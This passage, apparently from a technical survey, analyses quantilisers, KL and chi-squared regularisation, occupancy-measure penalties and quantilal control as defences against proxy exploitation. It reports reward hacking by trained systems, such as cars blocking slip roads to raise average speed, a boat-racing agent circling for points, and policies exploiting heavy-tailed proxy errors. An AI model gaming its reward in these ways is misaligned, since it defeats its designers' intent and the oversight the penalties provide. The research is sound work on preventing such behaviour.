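Farquhar and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for their own method, which rewards each step by its immediate result and an overseer's approval. Their example is move 37 in one of the Go program AlphaGo's games against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. A system restricted to moves that people consider sensible would probably never have played it. In Go the reward is exactly what the designer wants, so an incomprehensible move with a high expected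 reward is probably good. With a flawed reward, such a move might instead exploit the flaw, and people might not be able to tell whether it does. How much performance to give up therefore depends on how likely and how serious such exploits are.

Gillen accepts that the method would strongly limit capabilities until designers know much more about what people value. The intended use is a limited assistant that runs experiments or solves mathematical problems to help researchers find a more permanent solution. A commenter noted that people would always be tempted to let the system optimise slightly harder, since each small step would do little extra damage until one went too far. Gillen hoped that people would be less tempted to adjust q if it were derived from a measured error instead of set by hand, but conceded that they would still be tempted to bypass the limit.

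### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with a short output?

One objection is that quantilising adds little to an older safety proposal, which is to limit how much a system can output. On this view, a q-quantiliser scores about as well as a maximiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, which is about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

The argument assumes that γ picks strategies by generating random bit strings, each of which works like a program that describes a strategy. The argument has two halves, for a limit of n bits and q = 1/2ⁿ.

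1. *The quantiliser does at least as well as the maximiser.* A random string begins with any particular n-bit program with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the remaining bits can be ignored. The best n-bit strategy therefore makes up at least about 1/2ⁿ of γ. So everything in the top 1/2ⁿ of γ scores at least as well as that strategy.
2. *The maximiser does at least as well as the quantiliser.* A short program can generate a long, fixed list of random-looking strategies. Among the first 10 · 2ⁿ of them, there is almost certainly one from the top 1/2ⁿ of γ. The maximiser can name it by its position on the list, which takes about n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the program that generates the list.

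The two systems therefore perform about equally well, to within a constant number of bits. According to the objection, if a powerful maximiser with a 20-bit output is not safe enough, then neither is a quantiliser with a q of one in a million.

Random strategies are a poor base distribution for a quantiliser. Nearly all random commands to a robot would leave it twitching on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small before the robot did anything useful. At such a small q, the cost bound allows enormous harm.

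The argument is much weaker when γ describes human behaviour. The number of bits then measures how unusual an action is for a person, rather than the length of the program needed to describe it. A 0.25-quantiliser corresponds roughly to a system that outputs two bits to choose among four human attempts at the task. A maximiser limited in this way is best-of-N sampling with N = 4, which gives the same protection as the quantiliser.

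Suppose a harmful plan can be written as a 20-bit program, but a person would carry it out only once in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) choices. A quantiliser with a q of one in a million might choose the plan every time if γ consisted of random programs, but at most about once in a million choices if γ consisted of human actions.

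## How should closeness to the base distribution be measured?

The density ratio w(a) = P(a)/γ(a) compares the probability of an action under the new policy P with its probability under the base distribution γ. A quantiliser limits this ratio to 1/q for every action. Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence instead, and some researchers prefer the chi-squared divergence. Both divergences also depend on w, but the three measures differ in how strongly they penalise an action that P makes much more common.

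### Four restrictions and their bounds

The weakest restriction is a *support constraint*, which lets P use only actions that have nonzero probability under γ but sets no limit on the density ratio. If γ takes an action once in a million choices, that action can have an error of 100,000 and add only 0.1 to the average error under γ. P could take the same action every time, and its average error would then be 100,000.

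To get a bound from the density ratio, write the expected error under P as an average under γ:

E_P|X| = E_γ[w · |X|].

*Density-ratio cap.* If w is never above 1/q, the result is the quantiliser's cost bound, with the size of the error as the cost:

E_P|X| ≤ E_γ|X| / q.

*Chi-squared divergence.* By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of w² under γ equals the average of w under P, which is 1 + χ² by definition. So

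E_P|X| ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_γ[X²]).

*KL divergence.* For any positive number λ,

ln E_γ[exp(λX)] ≥ ln E_P[exp(λX)/w] ≥ E_P[λX − ln w] = λE_P[X] − KL.

The first step leaves out actions that P never takes, and the second holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Rearranging gives

E_P[X] ≤ (KL + ln E_γ[exp(λX)]) / λ.

The designer can use whichever λ gives the lowest bound. For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this bound is σ√(2 · KL).

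The bounds require different knowledge about the error X under γ. The bound from a cap requires only the average size of X, the chi-squared bound requires the average of X², and the KL bound requires the average of exp(λX). If X has a heavy right tail, the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0, so the KL bound is vacuous.

A q-quantiliser has a density ratio of 1/q for every action it takes, provided that its slice does not end partway through an action. Its KL divergence is therefore ln(1/q), and its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. For q = 0.1 these are 2.30 and 9. For any policy,

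KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln(highest density ratio),

so a cap limits both divergences, but a limit on KL does not limit the highest density ratio.

The next table applies each limit, set at the 0.1-quantiliser's value, to two earlier examples. In the first, γ takes an action once in 1,000 choices, and the proxy overrates that action by 110 points. The second has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the cap and chi-squared, underestimates count as zero.

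| Restriction | Highest possible chance of the disaster | Bound on expected error, rare disaster | Bound on expected error, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | 100% | 110 | None |
| KL at most 2.30 | 43% | 48 | 2.1 |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 9.6% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 4.0 |

The cap gives by far the best protection against the rare disaster. For normal noise, KL gives the tightest bound because it relies on large errors being extremely rare, and its advantage grows as selection gets stronger. At q = 0.01, the bounds are 3.0 for KL, 7.1 for chi-squared and 40 for the cap.

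### What an optimiser does under each limit

A system could satisfy a KL limit without going near the worst case, so the policy it would choose matters. If it maximises the expected proxy minus β times the KL divergence, its best policy gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β), so the density ratio grows exponentially with the score. With a chi-squared penalty, the density ratio is zero below a cut-off and grows linearly with the score above it.

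In the example of the firm that answers customers' letters, staff promise an impossible payment once in 1,000 replies, and each such promise is worth 100 points less than its score. The table compares the 0.1-quantiliser with a chi-squared penalty that produces the same chi-squared divergence (5.3), and with a KL penalty of β = 1. The KL divergence is 1.66 under that penalty, slightly less than the quantiliser's 1.71. (Both of the quantiliser's figures are lower than the formulas give because its slice ends partway through the voucher replies.)

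| Method | Density ratio of the promise | Chance of the promise | Mean proxy | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantiliser | 10 | 1% | 6.84 | 5.84 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16 | 1.6% | 6.85 | 5.26 |
| KL penalty | 94 | 9.4% | 7.12 | −2.24 |

The KL-penalised system makes the promise 94 times as often as the staff do, although its KL divergence from them is smaller than the quantiliser's. A larger β would make it safer, but the designer would need to know about the promise to see that β = 1 was too small.

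### How heavy tails defeat a KL limit

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average. They prove that, however high the target average and however small the allowed KL divergence from that distribution, some other distribution reaches the target within that limit.

The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Everything below t becomes slightly less likely to make room. The scores above t are each worth more than t, so they contribute more than c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

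(c/t) · ln(1 / P_γ(U > t)),

where P_γ(U > t) is the chance of such a score under γ. For a heavy-tailed score, this logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Suppose every score is at least 1 and the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. The average score is then 1.5. With c = 10, the new average is over 16 for every threshold in the table.

| Threshold t | Chance of a higher score under γ | Chance under the new policy | KL | Chi-squared | Highest density ratio |
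|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ |

The policy in the last row almost always behaves like γ. Its average score is high because one in 100,000 of its choices has an enormous score.

A density-ratio cap rules this out because the construction needs a ratio of (c/t)/P_γ(U > t), which grows without limit as t increases whenever the average score is finite. A chi-squared limit rules it out only if the scores have finite variance. For example, if the chance of a score above x were 1/x^1.5, the average would be finite but the variance infinite, and the construction with t = 1,000,000 would have a chi-squared divergence of about 0.1.

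The second theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the average of a light-tailed quantity, and that this average returns to its value under γ as the divergence shrinks to zero. Together, the two theorems imply that if the true value is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy while its expected true value barely differs from the base model's. Selecting by a threshold leads to the same outcome under slightly stronger conditions.

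Language models choose one token at a time, so Kwa and colleagues needed a third theorem to show that a model could carry out the construction. They rely on the facts that each chosen token is added to the text with no outside randomness and that the score depends only on the finished text. It is therefore possible to reweight whole texts as above and then work out which next-token probabilities would produce the reweighted distribution. The divergence at each token is, on average, no larger than the divergence between the distributions over whole texts.

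A model with a maximum text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorems are still a useful guide if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems prove that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one of many families that score highly when a system maximises the proxy minus a fixed multiple of the KL divergence. They think training is more likely to increase both the proxy and the divergence, in which case the true value might also rise.

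They are more worried about two other designs. In one, the designer passes the average reward through a function with an upper limit before subtracting the KL divergence. Once the reward is close to that limit, the system can improve its objective only by reducing the divergence, which brings its true value back towards the base model's.

The other design keeps the KL divergence at or below a fixed target, as some developers do by adjusting the penalty during training. Kwa and colleagues imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the proxy, and how large the exploited errors are. All of these use up the allowed divergence. When the proxy is already very high, making ordinary answers worse barely lowers it and leaves more divergence for extreme exploits. They expect the true value to end up near the base model's in this case, but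 their argument is informal.

### When a KL penalty works

The fourth theorem gives conditions under which a KL penalty succeeds. If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the designer weakens the penalty.

Independence makes this work because the weight exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The system shifts towards higher true values exactly as it would if it could see them, and shifts separately towards higher errors. (If the tails are only as light as an exponential's, a weak enough penalty makes the total weight infinite and no best policy exists.)

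Suppose V and X are independent and standard normal. The best KL-penalised policy has an expected true value of 1/β, an equal expected error, and a KL divergence of 1/β². A 0.01-quantiliser has a divergence of 4.61 and an expected true value of 1.88. At the same divergence, the KL-penalised policy has an expected true value of 2.15, so the KL penalty is the better restriction for well-behaved noise. It still leaves the same regressional shortfall, since half of the gain in the proxy is error.

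If errors are not independent of the true value, the theorem gives no assurance, even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent.

### Chi-squared regularisation and coverage

A density-ratio cap protects best against rare errors, but it would be hard to enforce on a trained model because it applies to every possible output, including those too rare to appear in a test. A penalty on an average is easier to apply. Chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalises extreme ratios much more. An action that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as 1,000 in the chi-squared average but only as ln 1,000, or about 6.9, in the KL average.

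In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for chi-squared regularisation when a system learns from a fixed set of human judgements. They modify direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. In the training formula, they replace the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

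A short calculation explains the benefit. Suppose the proxy's root-mean-square error under γ is e, which a designer can estimate by testing the proxy on ordinary actions. By the chi-squared bound, the proxy misjudges any policy P by at most e√(1 + χ²(P)). Let the designer choose the policy with the highest cautious score,

E_P[U] − e√(1 + χ²(P)).

The chosen policy's true value is at least its cautious score, which is at least the cautious score of any other policy P*. That score in turn is at most 2e√(1 + χ²(P*)) below the true value of P*. The designer therefore loses at most

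2e√(1 + χ²(P*))

compared with P*.

This is a form of pessimism, because it gives a policy a low score when there is little evidence about it. How useful the result is depends on coverage. If P* always takes an action that has probability p under γ, then 1 + χ²(P*) = 1/p. With e = 0.1 and an action that people take once in 100 choices, the loss is at most 2 points. If they take it once in a million choices, the bound is 200 points, which is probably useless.

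The guarantee only requires γ to have good coverage of the policy that the designer hopes to match, rather than every policy. Without the penalty, the system might choose any policy the proxy overrates, so the designer would need good coverage of all of them. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their method, with an error that shrinks as the number of human judgements grows.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

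A designer may not know a proxy's average error but may have reason to think that the proxy correlates with the true reward in ordinary situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

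Requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but few people would call this reward hacking. Comparing the result with the base policy also gives a clear threshold, so a mediocre system that does at least as well as the base policy has not hacked its reward.

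In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving the two are correlated. A system trained on speed alone used its cars to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

By this definition, the regressional shortfall is not reward hacking, because the selected option is still better than average. Heavy-tailed noise that is independent of the true value does not count as reward hacking either, because selecting by a threshold then never takes the true value below the average.

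### The guarantee from a correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy cannot hack an r-correlated proxy if it raises the proxy enough relative to its chi-squared divergence. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The difference U − rV then averages zero under the base policy and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives

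gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The designer can therefore train a system to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The multiple is smaller when the correlation is higher. The guarantee does not apply if the new policy reaches situations that never occur under the base policy, or takes actions that the base policy never takes in the same situation.

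For the normal noise used earlier, with a correlation of 0.71, the bound guarantees that a 0.5-quantiliser gains at least 0.13 standard deviations of true value, and the actual gain is 0.56. For a 0.1-quantiliser, the actual gain is 1.24, but the bound is −0.52, so it does not rule out reward hacking. At q = 0.1, the bound is positive only if the correlation is above about 0.81.

Imitating the base policy exactly makes the bound zero, so a system that successfully maximises the bound will never do worse than the base policy, though it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for any correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In some other problems, even with a very low correlation, maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy.

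### Why limit the situations as well as the actions?

Language model developers usually compare the actions that the new policy and the base policy would take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there, with less weight on later steps.

Comparing only the actions of two policies can miss the effect of small changes that accumulate. In their simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, the system decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions are very similar to the base policy's, but over time it takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the glucose levels that the two policies produce would reveal the problem.

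Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every penalty based on KL, chi-squared or many similar divergences between action distributions, however the designer scales it, there is a problem in which a policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its answer does not affect which question comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

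Occupancy measures are harder to work with because nobody can calculate them exactly in a large environment. *Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO) trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. It uses the network's output to estimate the density ratio, and penalises the new policy wherever this estimate is high. Kwa and colleagues note that KL's weakness with heavy tails remains when it is applied to occupancy measures instead of actions.

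### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic and diabetes tasks and on three others. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes got extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant look watered. In the last task, they trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one in place of the true reward.

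The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
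| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Without a penalty, every system did much worse than its base policy. The diabetes task gives the clearest evidence for measuring closeness by occupancy. In that task, penalising differences from the base policy's actions brought no improvement over the base policy, while penalising differences from its occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a system trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4.

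The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task. For the chatbot, its advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In another version of the pandemic test, which compared only the situations reached, KL did slightly better than chi-squared, at −10.24 against −10.68.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. A designer who lacks the true reward could not do this, so the results are closer to what each method can achieve than to what a designer should expect.

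### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them, a method they call Max-Min.

The worst case has an exact formula. With both rewards again in standard deviations from their averages, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

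r · E_P[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_P[U]²).

Raising the proxy requires some departure from the base policy, and E_P[U]² is the part of the chi-squared divergence that raises it. The rest of the departure is unrelated to the proxy, and in the worst case all of it lowers the true reward. ORPO penalises the whole divergence, so it over-penalises changes that raise the proxy efficiently.

In the normal example, the exact formula raises the guarantee only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.14 for the 0.5-quantiliser and from −0.52 to −0.48 for the 0.1-quantiliser. So the earlier bound was pessimistic mainly because it allowed for the worst possible true reward. A correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true reward that falls when a system picks from the top tenth.

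Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's second network received too little training to estimate density ratios well, and that the system still reached some situations the base policy never did. They trained this network for longer in their own method.

The next table gives the true reward and the worst-case reward in their experiments. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations relative to the base policy and exclude situations the base policy never reached. The true rewards for diabetes are in thousands.

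| Task | True reward, base policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

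Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, often by a large margin. Results on the true reward were mixed. ORPO did better in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO but not Max-Min fell below the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition both papers use.

Every worst-case figure is negative, however, whereas the base policy would score zero. None of the trained systems therefore had a guarantee against reward hacking, even though most improved the true reward in practice. A perfect Max-Min optimiser would never score below zero, because it could always imitate the base policy. The ORPO figure for traffic also implies a chi-squared divergence of roughly 400 million, so the theorem that motivated ORPO cannot explain its good performance there.

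Liu and colleagues tried to make the worst case less extreme by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Under this assumption, the worst case became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But when they tested the same systems with the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from training, the worst case fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

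Both methods also require a value for r, which a designer usually cannot measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues found that assuming a moderate correlation, around 0.3 to 0.4, gave the most robust systems. In the traffic task, a system trained for a correlation of 0.3 had a worst-case score of −22 when evaluated at 0.9, while a system trained for 0.9 scored about −9,300. In theory the second system should have done at least as well, since it was trained for that correlation. The extra caution from assuming a lower correlation may have compensated for errors in training and in the estimated density ratios.

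## Do the guarantees survive many decisions?

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution γ, but this bound covers only a single choice. Most useful systems make many choices, and some harms depend on how those choices combine. If a system quantilises each choice separately, a particular combination can become far more than 1/q times as likely as under γ.

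### Choosing separately and choosing jointly

Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, a player picks a number between 0 and 1 and gets that many points. Under γ every number is equally likely, and q is 12.5 per cent.

A system that quantilises each game separately always picks two numbers above 0.875. Under γ, both numbers are that high in one round out of 64, so a harm that occurs only when both are high becomes 64 times as common. A system that quantilises the pair ranks pairs by their total and picks from the top eighth, which contains every pair with a total of at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95. Both of its numbers exceed 0.875 in one round out of eight, which is eight times as often as under γ. No harm can become more than eight times as common under this system.

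Choosing separately scores higher, averaging 1.875 points in total against 1.667 for choosing jointly, but only because it departs further from γ. A joint quantiliser that also allowed a factor of 64 would average 1.882. Keeping the total factor at 8 with separate choices would require a q of about 0.35 in each game, and the average would be 1.646.

### Compounding over longer sequences

With T separate steps, the factor can reach (1/q)^T.

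| Steps | Highest factor with q = 0.5 at each step | q at each step that keeps the factor at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.40 |
| 20 | About a million | 0.79 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 0.95 |

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two options that people choose equally often. Any particular sequence of choices then has about a one-in-a-million chance under γ. A 0.5-quantiliser takes the higher-scoring option at every step, so it follows the same sequence every time. If that sequence is disastrous, a one-in-a-million event becomes certain, even though people choose each individual action half the time.

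Raising q to 0.79 at each step restores the limit but leaves little room for improvement. If the scores at the 20 steps are independent and standard normal under γ, quantilising each step separately raises the expected total by 7.2 points. A 0.01-quantiliser that picks among whole plans has the same limit of 100 and raises the expected total by 11.9 points.

Carey took the second approach in his three simulated tasks. He treated an entire policy as one action and ranked complete recorded runs by total proxy score. In theory this leaves a single choice, so nothing compounds. But a system that quantilises whole plans has to score a plan before carrying it out, so it must predict how the world will respond at every step.

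Longer plans are also more likely to go wrong under the base distribution. If people cause a serious accident on one day in 10,000, a plan that lasts 100 days has about a 1 per cent chance of one. A 0.01-quantiliser could then cause an accident nearly every time without violating its bound.

### When costs simply add up

The bound does not compound over many decisions if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, and the decisions are independent, so that no choice affects the options or costs of the next. Quantilising a decision multiplies its expected cost by at most 1/q, so the expected total grows by at most the same factor, however many decisions there are.

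Many ordinary harms do not add up like this. Suppose the firm that answers customers' letters receives 1,000 of them and will go bankrupt if it gives more than 100 refunds. Its staff refund 4 per cent of customers, or about 40, and would exceed 100 less than once in a trillion batches of letters. A 0.1-quantiliser refunds 40 per cent, or about 400. The money paid out grows tenfold, as the additive bound allows, but bankruptcy becomes almost certain.

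In Taylor's more exotic example, an AI system trades a single share every minute. Under γ, it buys or sells with equal probability. Unknown to the designer, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 in a file, which it runs as a program after a million minutes. If the system sells in the right minutes, the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is only twice as likely as under γ, so the additive assumption implies that this system has at most twice the cost of random trading.

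Taylor notes that separate quantilising would not itself lead to this outcome, and thinks it is usually not dangerous. The example is an objection to the assumption, which would allow a trading system that did write such a program. Taylor leaves open whether an intermediate assumption could allow separate quantilising but still rule out the program.

### Quantilal control

In most tasks, one decision changes the situation for the next. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completed a method for quantilising in this setting. The method applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with a fixed list of states and actions. The current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a known reward, which serves as the proxy.

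Each state may also have a hidden penalty that is never negative. The designer knows only that the penalty averages at most k under a trusted base policy. Kosoy looks for the policy with the best total reward after the worst penalties that this condition allows, and calls it *quantilal*. The worst case comes when the entire penalty sits on the state that the new policy visits most often relative to the base policy, so the designer can count on

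average reward − k · (highest ratio of time spent in any state).

This is Taylor's formula for a single choice, with the share of time spent in each state replacing the probability of each action. The ratio applies to the whole run, so it does not compound with each step.

A small example shows how this differs from quantilising each action. A machine produces 0 units an hour when cold, 1 when warm and 2 when hot. Running it fast for an hour makes it one level hotter, unless it is already hot, and running it slowly for an hour makes it one level cooler, unless it is already cold. A human operator runs it fast about one hour in ten when it is cold or warm, and always slowly when it is hot. In this example, k is 0.05 units an hour, and all hours count equally.

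| Policy | Time cold | Time warm | Time hot | Average output | Highest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.2-quantiliser every hour | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.80 | 20 | −0.20 |
| Quantilal policy | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Always fast | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 100 | −3 |

The hourly quantiliser never makes an action more than five times as likely as the operator does, but it spends 20 times as long in the hot state as the operator does, because reaching that state takes two fast hours in a row. The quantilal policy makes no state more than five times as common as it is under the operator. It always runs the machine fast when it is cold, runs it fast one time in ten when it is warm, and always cools it when it is hot.

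In the single-choice setting, the best policy is a top slice of γ, but with many decisions that slice may be impossible to achieve. With a limit of 5, the machine would have to be warm half the time and hot 5 per cent of the time, which the quantilal policy happens to achieve. With a limit of 10, it would have to be warm 90 per cent of the time, which is impossible because the temperature changes after every warm hour.

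Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy always exists and need not depend on how the current state was reached. If the importance of later steps shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step, the policy also need not depend on how much time has passed. An ordinary optimal policy has the same properties. But a quantilal policy may have to choose at random, as the machine's policy does when the machine is warm, and it can depend on the starting state, because the worst penalties depend on that state.

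Kosoy's earlier algorithm could approximate the quantilal policy to any accuracy, and the 2018 post gives an exact one. It solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the share of time spent on each action in each state, together with the guarantee G. The program makes G as large as possible under these constraints:

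- The shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and are consistent with the starting state and the transition probabilities.
- The policy spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
- For every other state, G is at most the average reward minus k times the ratio of time spent there.

Dividing an action's share by its state's total share gives the probability of taking that action in that state. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilising in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimising, but the size includes the number of states, which is enormous for most real tasks. The designer must also know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. Kosoy planned to extend the method to environments that the system must learn about as it acts.

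The total penalty must still be a sum over time, now of penalties for individual states, so the method does not cover harms that depend on a sequence of states. The quantilal policy changes the machine's temperature every hour, while the operator changes it about one hour in five. If 20 changes in a row crack the metal, the operator would crack it in about one 20-hour stretch out of 25 million, and the quantilal policy would crack it on the first day.

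The designer could prevent this by including the number of recent changes in the definition of a state. The operator would almost never reach a state with 20 changes in a row, so the quantilal policy would have to avoid it too. Similarly, a running count of refunds would protect the firm from bankruptcy. But this requires the designer to guess which part of the history matters. Recording the whole history would cover every case, including Taylor's share trader, though it could require up to 2^1,000,000 states.

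### Randomising over where the reward comes from

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent that avoids compounding more simply. The agent picks one state at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, then stays there permanently.

Its guarantee assumes that at most a fraction f of the states show a false reward, rather than relying on a model of human behaviour. It also assumes an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state from every other and stay in any state, and where good states are plentiful, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ.

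With a threshold of δ, at least 1 − δ of all states then pass, so at most f/(1 − δ) of the passing states are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing and the others are worth exactly δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². Under the same assumptions, an agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one can lose almost everything, as can a maximiser, because both settle on a single observed value that might come from a corrupt state. If corruption is unlimited, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

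Staying in one state is rarely an option outside toy problems. Picking at random among high-scoring policies is an obvious extension, but it can fail badly if there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state with a very high reward. Most of the top policies may then get their reward from that state, so choosing randomly among them doesn't reliably avoid it. Adding randomness to individual actions fails for a similar reason when most actions lead to the corrupt state.

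The paper's general agent therefore looks for policies that draw their rewards from separate groups of states, and prefers policies with larger groups. Each policy has to earn at least δ from its own group, with every state in the group contributing an equal minimum share. If the groups contain N states in total, of which C are corrupt, the agent's average true reward is at least δ · (1 − C/N). An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states can meet this condition only if δ is close to zero, which makes the guarantee weak. The general agent also has to evaluate every possible policy, which the paper accepts is impractical.

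The experiments used the simple agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and the softmax version chooses more randomly. The last column is the average that the quantilising agent's definition implies.

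| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser beat both alternatives in nearly every case, even though none of these grids has enough good tiles for the guarantee to apply. With one goal tile, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rose. No tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should select the same tiles and give the same average. The simulated agent must therefore have departed from the definition.

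Outcomes also vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Making only one random choice prevents compounding, but it also makes a bad choice permanent. With four goal tiles, an agent that follows the definition ends up on the corrupt tile in one run out of five and stays there.

How this would carry over to realistic tasks depends on how common corrupt options are. The paper discusses a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so the paper speculates that a quantiliser might give up about a fifth of the observed reward and pick among many ways of winning. The paper assumes that the agent cannot create new corruption, for instance by tampering with its own sensors, and leaves open the case where it can.

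### Short rounds with human evaluation

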